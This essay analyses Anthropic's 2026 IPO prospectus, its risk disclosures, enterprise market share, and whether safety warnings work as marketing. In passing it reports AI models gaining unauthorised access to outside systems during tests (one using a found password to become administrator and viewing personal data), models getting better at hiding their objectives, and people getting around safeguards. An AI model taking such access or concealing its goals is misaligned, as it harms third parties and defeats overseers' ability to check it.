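The securities regulator doesn't vouch for the document's contents, and Anthropic printed the standard notice on the cover page that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The document's reliability depends mostly on the threat of lawsuits.

That threat affects some statements more than others, and does little to limit warnings about the future. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section is about four and a half times as long as Meta's was. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had a 50,400-word risk section, so great length is weak evidence of unusual candour.

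Statements about the past are stronger evidence. US courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Anthropic therefore had good reason to disclose that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials and looked at someone's personal information. Mills adds that Anthropic found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Anthropic also conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

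Chakravorti objects that Anthropic counts a harm in its prospectus only if it might cost shareholders money. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the risks to everyone else. He has an interest in the idea, since he runs a register of AI harms that could supply much of the content. But he is right about the gap, because a safety commitment that protects other people is relevant to a prospectus only if breaking it would hurt the company.

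### What customers pay for

The best figure supporting the idea that safety attracts customers comes from a 2024 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. Companies moving to a new language model most often gave security and safety as a reason (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). The four figures are close, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

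The top category also combines protection for the buyer with protection for the public. A bank that cares about security and safety probably wants to keep its records private and avoid being embarrassed by its chatbot. The bank would also benefit from a lower risk of a bioweapon attack, but it has little reason to pay extra for that, because banks that bought a competitor's model would benefit too. Menlo attributed Anthropic's gains that year to some companies switching when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the best model available.

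Survey estimates of how much business Anthropic has won since then vary widely. Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on language models and OpenAI had 27%, according to VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature*. The venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed technology chiefs at large companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that this survey put OpenAI's share at about 56% and that respondents expected Anthropic's to reach 18% in 2026. Each survey favours the company its investor backed, but the samples also differed, since a16z left out AI coding start-ups.

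Sources agree more about why Anthropic grew. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* attributes a large part of its gains to coding. So does a survey of about 500 firms by Enterprise Technology Research, according to SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now?*. In that survey, the share of firms using Claude and planning to continue rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026. VentureBeat argues that customers chose Claude because it was more predictable, and quotes an executive who liked that its writing had suffered less as the models became more intelligent. These customers were buying a better product and would probably have bought it from a company with no policy on catastrophic risk, although its predictability may well come partly from safety research.

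Some safety measures put customers off, such as keeping their data to investigate misuse. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) reports that data retention terms can matter more to buyers than a model's test scores. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz thinks this was mainly because its models had become less useful relative to OpenAI's, but he also mentions problems with data retention on Claude Fable, which Anthropic discusses in its prospectus.

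If a company lost its customers' trust, many of them would take a while to leave. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of every 100 respondents, 47 said their company had replaced the model in a working system in the past year. For about 33 of those 47, the change took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and for only about six was it almost effortless. Some of these changes may have been upgrades from the same supplier, so fewer companies may have changed supplier.

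But even customers who stay can do damage by quickly cutting their usage. Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to computing, some of it in minimum payments that it owes whatever the demand. Mowshowitz gives its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter as 11%, so if its costs had stayed the same, losing about a ninth of its revenue would have wiped out that profit. A scandal that scared off a modest share of customers could therefore be expensive. A delayed model could be too, so the same figures don't always favour safety.

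### How Anthropic describes the danger to different people

Anthropic's descriptions of the danger vary a good deal with the audience.

| Audience | What Anthropic or its leaders say | Stated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Investors, in the prospectus | Advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | None |
| Recruits, in job advertisements from 2024 and 2025 | AI should be "safe and beneficial for our users and for society as a whole" | None |
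| The public, in Dario Amodei's remarks | AI might destroy humanity | 10% to 25% |

These statements don't contradict each other, but they leave very different impressions. Someone who read only the prospectus would learn that concerns "have been raised" by unnamed people inside and outside the company, but not that the chief executive puts the odds at between one in ten and one in four. Mowshowitz, who noticed the passive wording, thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

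Anthropic could have left out the number for innocent reasons. Lawyers dislike estimates that nobody can check, and Amodei's figure was already public. Investors also can't avoid the risk of human extinction by choosing a different company's shares. Anthropic was more specific about dangers that could cause investors to lose money. It warned that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned "may decline", because the models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reported.

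The differences are harder to excuse when they concern what the company plans to do. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that its core plan was to have AI do more and more of the work of improving AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. It also told them that it would not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Yet in September Amodei had already called for the whole industry to slow down. He can consistently want everyone to slow down and still race if they don't. But an investor who read the prospectus and a citizen who read his September essay could easily have concluded that Anthropic wanted opposite things.

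Investors pay attention to how Anthropic is governed. Before the filing, PitchBook, an investment research firm, scored the company's governance at 8.0 and expected the prospectus to move the score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5. The main unknowns were whether the founders would get control and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status. These questions matter even to investors with no opinion about AI safety, because who can overrule whom affects the share price.

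### What a safety reputation costs with governments

A reputation for caution can win a company a hearing from officials writing rules, but it can also make enemies. Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It said officials might investigate it, enforce rules against it but not against similar rivals, or treat it worse in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It still said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

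Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, because customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts. President Trump had already mocked Amodei in a social media post in September, and a divided appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain label the same month. Anthropic had kept its promise on military use and was still warning of damage to its reputation. Keeping a commitment therefore doesn't always improve a company's standing, which depends on who is judging it.

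Some critics think Anthropic gets credit for supporting regulation without accepting much of it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses the company of trying to weaken or kill strong rules in the EU, California and New York. Its complaints include Anthropic's opposition to penalties that would apply before any harm had occurred. Anthropic did ask for such penalties to be removed from California's SB 1047, then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It later endorsed SB 53. This record is consistent with wanting moderate regulation or with wanting to be seen supporting whatever is likely to pass, and public endorsements don't show which.

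### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many critics go further and say that talk of catastrophe is itself a sales technique. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that customers who hear AI could end civilisation will infer that it can handle their emails. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends it to. The argument could therefore hold even if Jacob Coxon was sincere when he wrote in his resignation post that the fear was "not a marketing stunt".

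Other versions concern investors and regulators. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that people who call their own product a threat to humanity are also calling it important enough to deserve unprecedented investment. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argues that stories about escaped AI agents impress investors. According to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), cigarette companies fought regulation by spreading doubt about the harm they were doing, whereas AI companies flood the debate with possible future harms. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that talk of such harms draws attention away from data centres and military AI.

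Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence against the claim that talk of extinction helps to sell shares. In a document written for people buying shares, the company used milder language than Amodei uses in public, even though its lawyers had good reason to list dangers. This isn't conclusive, because investors had already heard the stronger warnings, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have thought that more of them would raise the price.

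Serazio's own research on television advertising counts against his claim about customers. He studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The companies offer to organise a book club or help with a eulogy, and none seems to have advertised that its product might kill people.

The reaction to Coxon's resignation also makes the warnings look like a poor strategy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the AI companies as "in full panic" about public opinion. The resignation post had 142 million views, members of Congress from both parties called for action, and the companies feared that politicians would rush to slow or stop AI before the elections. Researchers may cite a 10% chance of extinction to express great uncertainty, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that ordinary people hear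 it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give those odds for its next aircraft.

None of this shows that the warnings are bad for business overall. Two months of headlines about extinction did not stop Anthropic from listing its shares in November. For years, according to The State of AI, warning about the danger had been a low-risk way for Anthropic to stand out from OpenAI, and it became risky only when the same claims had to go into a legal document. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the pause commitment was still in force when Anthropic was worth $183 billion and had been dropped by the time it was worth $380 billion. The author acknowledges that the dates can't prove motive.

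Two of Amodei's decisions might reveal more about his motives because he may have given up a lot by making them. One came during OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, when its board offered him the job of chief executive and proposed a merger with Anthropic. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach says that Amodei could not have made a greater sacrifice to show his sincerity than refusing. That seems too strong, because most founders with a promising company of their own would hesitate to take over one whose staff were threatening to leave, whatever they thought about safety.

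The other decision was to hold back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The podcaster Rob Wiblin thought releasing it could have raised Anthropic's revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. *Against credulous AI hype* replies that he had not considered whether Anthropic was building excitement for an unfinished model before a share sale. The model was at least finished enough for the companies that had access to it. But Anthropic's shortage of computing power would have limited sales, so Wiblin's estimate is probably too high.

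The argument about marketing is partly about whether the danger is real. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport, a computer scientist, accuses the companies of "doom trolling" and asks them to explain the benefits and costs of their tools like any other consumer business. He is sure that companies can build useful AI products without risking a catastrophe. If he is right, they could drop the warnings and lose nothing. But researchers at these companies who disagree with him could follow his advice only by hiding their beliefs about the danger from the people it would affect.

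### How OpenAI and Microsoft present themselves

OpenAI's public case for its caution is iterative deployment, which means releasing models and repairing the faults that emerge. When OpenAI finds and repairs a fault, it can present this as the method working. The same fault would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, because Anthropic has presented itself as the careful company and would look like a fraud. Even so, OpenAI had trouble explaining the Hugging Face attack this way, because the victim was another company that had never agreed to take part in the experiment.

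In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if they can complete it only by getting around the rules.

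Large companies are likely to find this commitment appealing, because a business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts wants to be able to stop the agent. Customers could test the promise by giving a model a job that it can't finish without breaking a rule. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train anything, and a revised version is not supposed to guide development until 2027. The commitment will cost Microsoft money if its models give up on tasks that a competitor's models complete by cheating, and customers notice only the unfinished work.

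### How reputation affects compliance and honesty

A company that has built its brand on safety has more to lose from breaking a promise. Staff can use this in internal arguments, as Anthropic's staff did when they pointed out that the company would have to explain publicly why it had loosened a jailbreak filter. The argument works best when outsiders can see and understand the breach. Most of Anthropic's customers would have understood immediately if it had given in to the Pentagon, but very few could say whether it has weakened a threshold for automated research.

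The same brand also makes it more expensive to admit a problem. Suppose a company discovers a lapse that would cost it $500 million in lost business if it confessed, and $2 billion if someone else exposed it later. If the company cares only about money, hiding the lapse pays when the chance of exposure is below 25%. If customers expect better of the company, so that confessing would cost $1 billion and exposure still $2 billion, hiding the lapse pays when that chance is below 50%.

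| Invented case | Cost of confessing | Cost if exposed later | Hiding pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reputation | $500 million | $2 billion | 25% |
| Strong safety reputation | $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% |
| Strong safety reputation, with a harsher penalty for concealment | $1 billion | $5 billion | 20% |

Customers and journalists encourage companies to hide problems when they punish a company almost as severely for admitting a problem as for hiding one. Outside audits help by making exposure more likely, and laws that require companies to report incidents help by adding a penalty for concealment.

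A stock market listing can make frank statements about safety a legal liability. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Someone harmed by Claude could quote Amodei to show that the company knew about the danger. Shareholders who lose money could compare an optimistic statement to investors with a gloomy safety report. Anthropic's lawyers now have a reason to read every Risk Report before it comes out, and they will find vague sentences easier to defend than frank ones. Anthropic has published only one full quarter's results since it grew this large, and it has not yet had to write a damaging safety report as a listed company.
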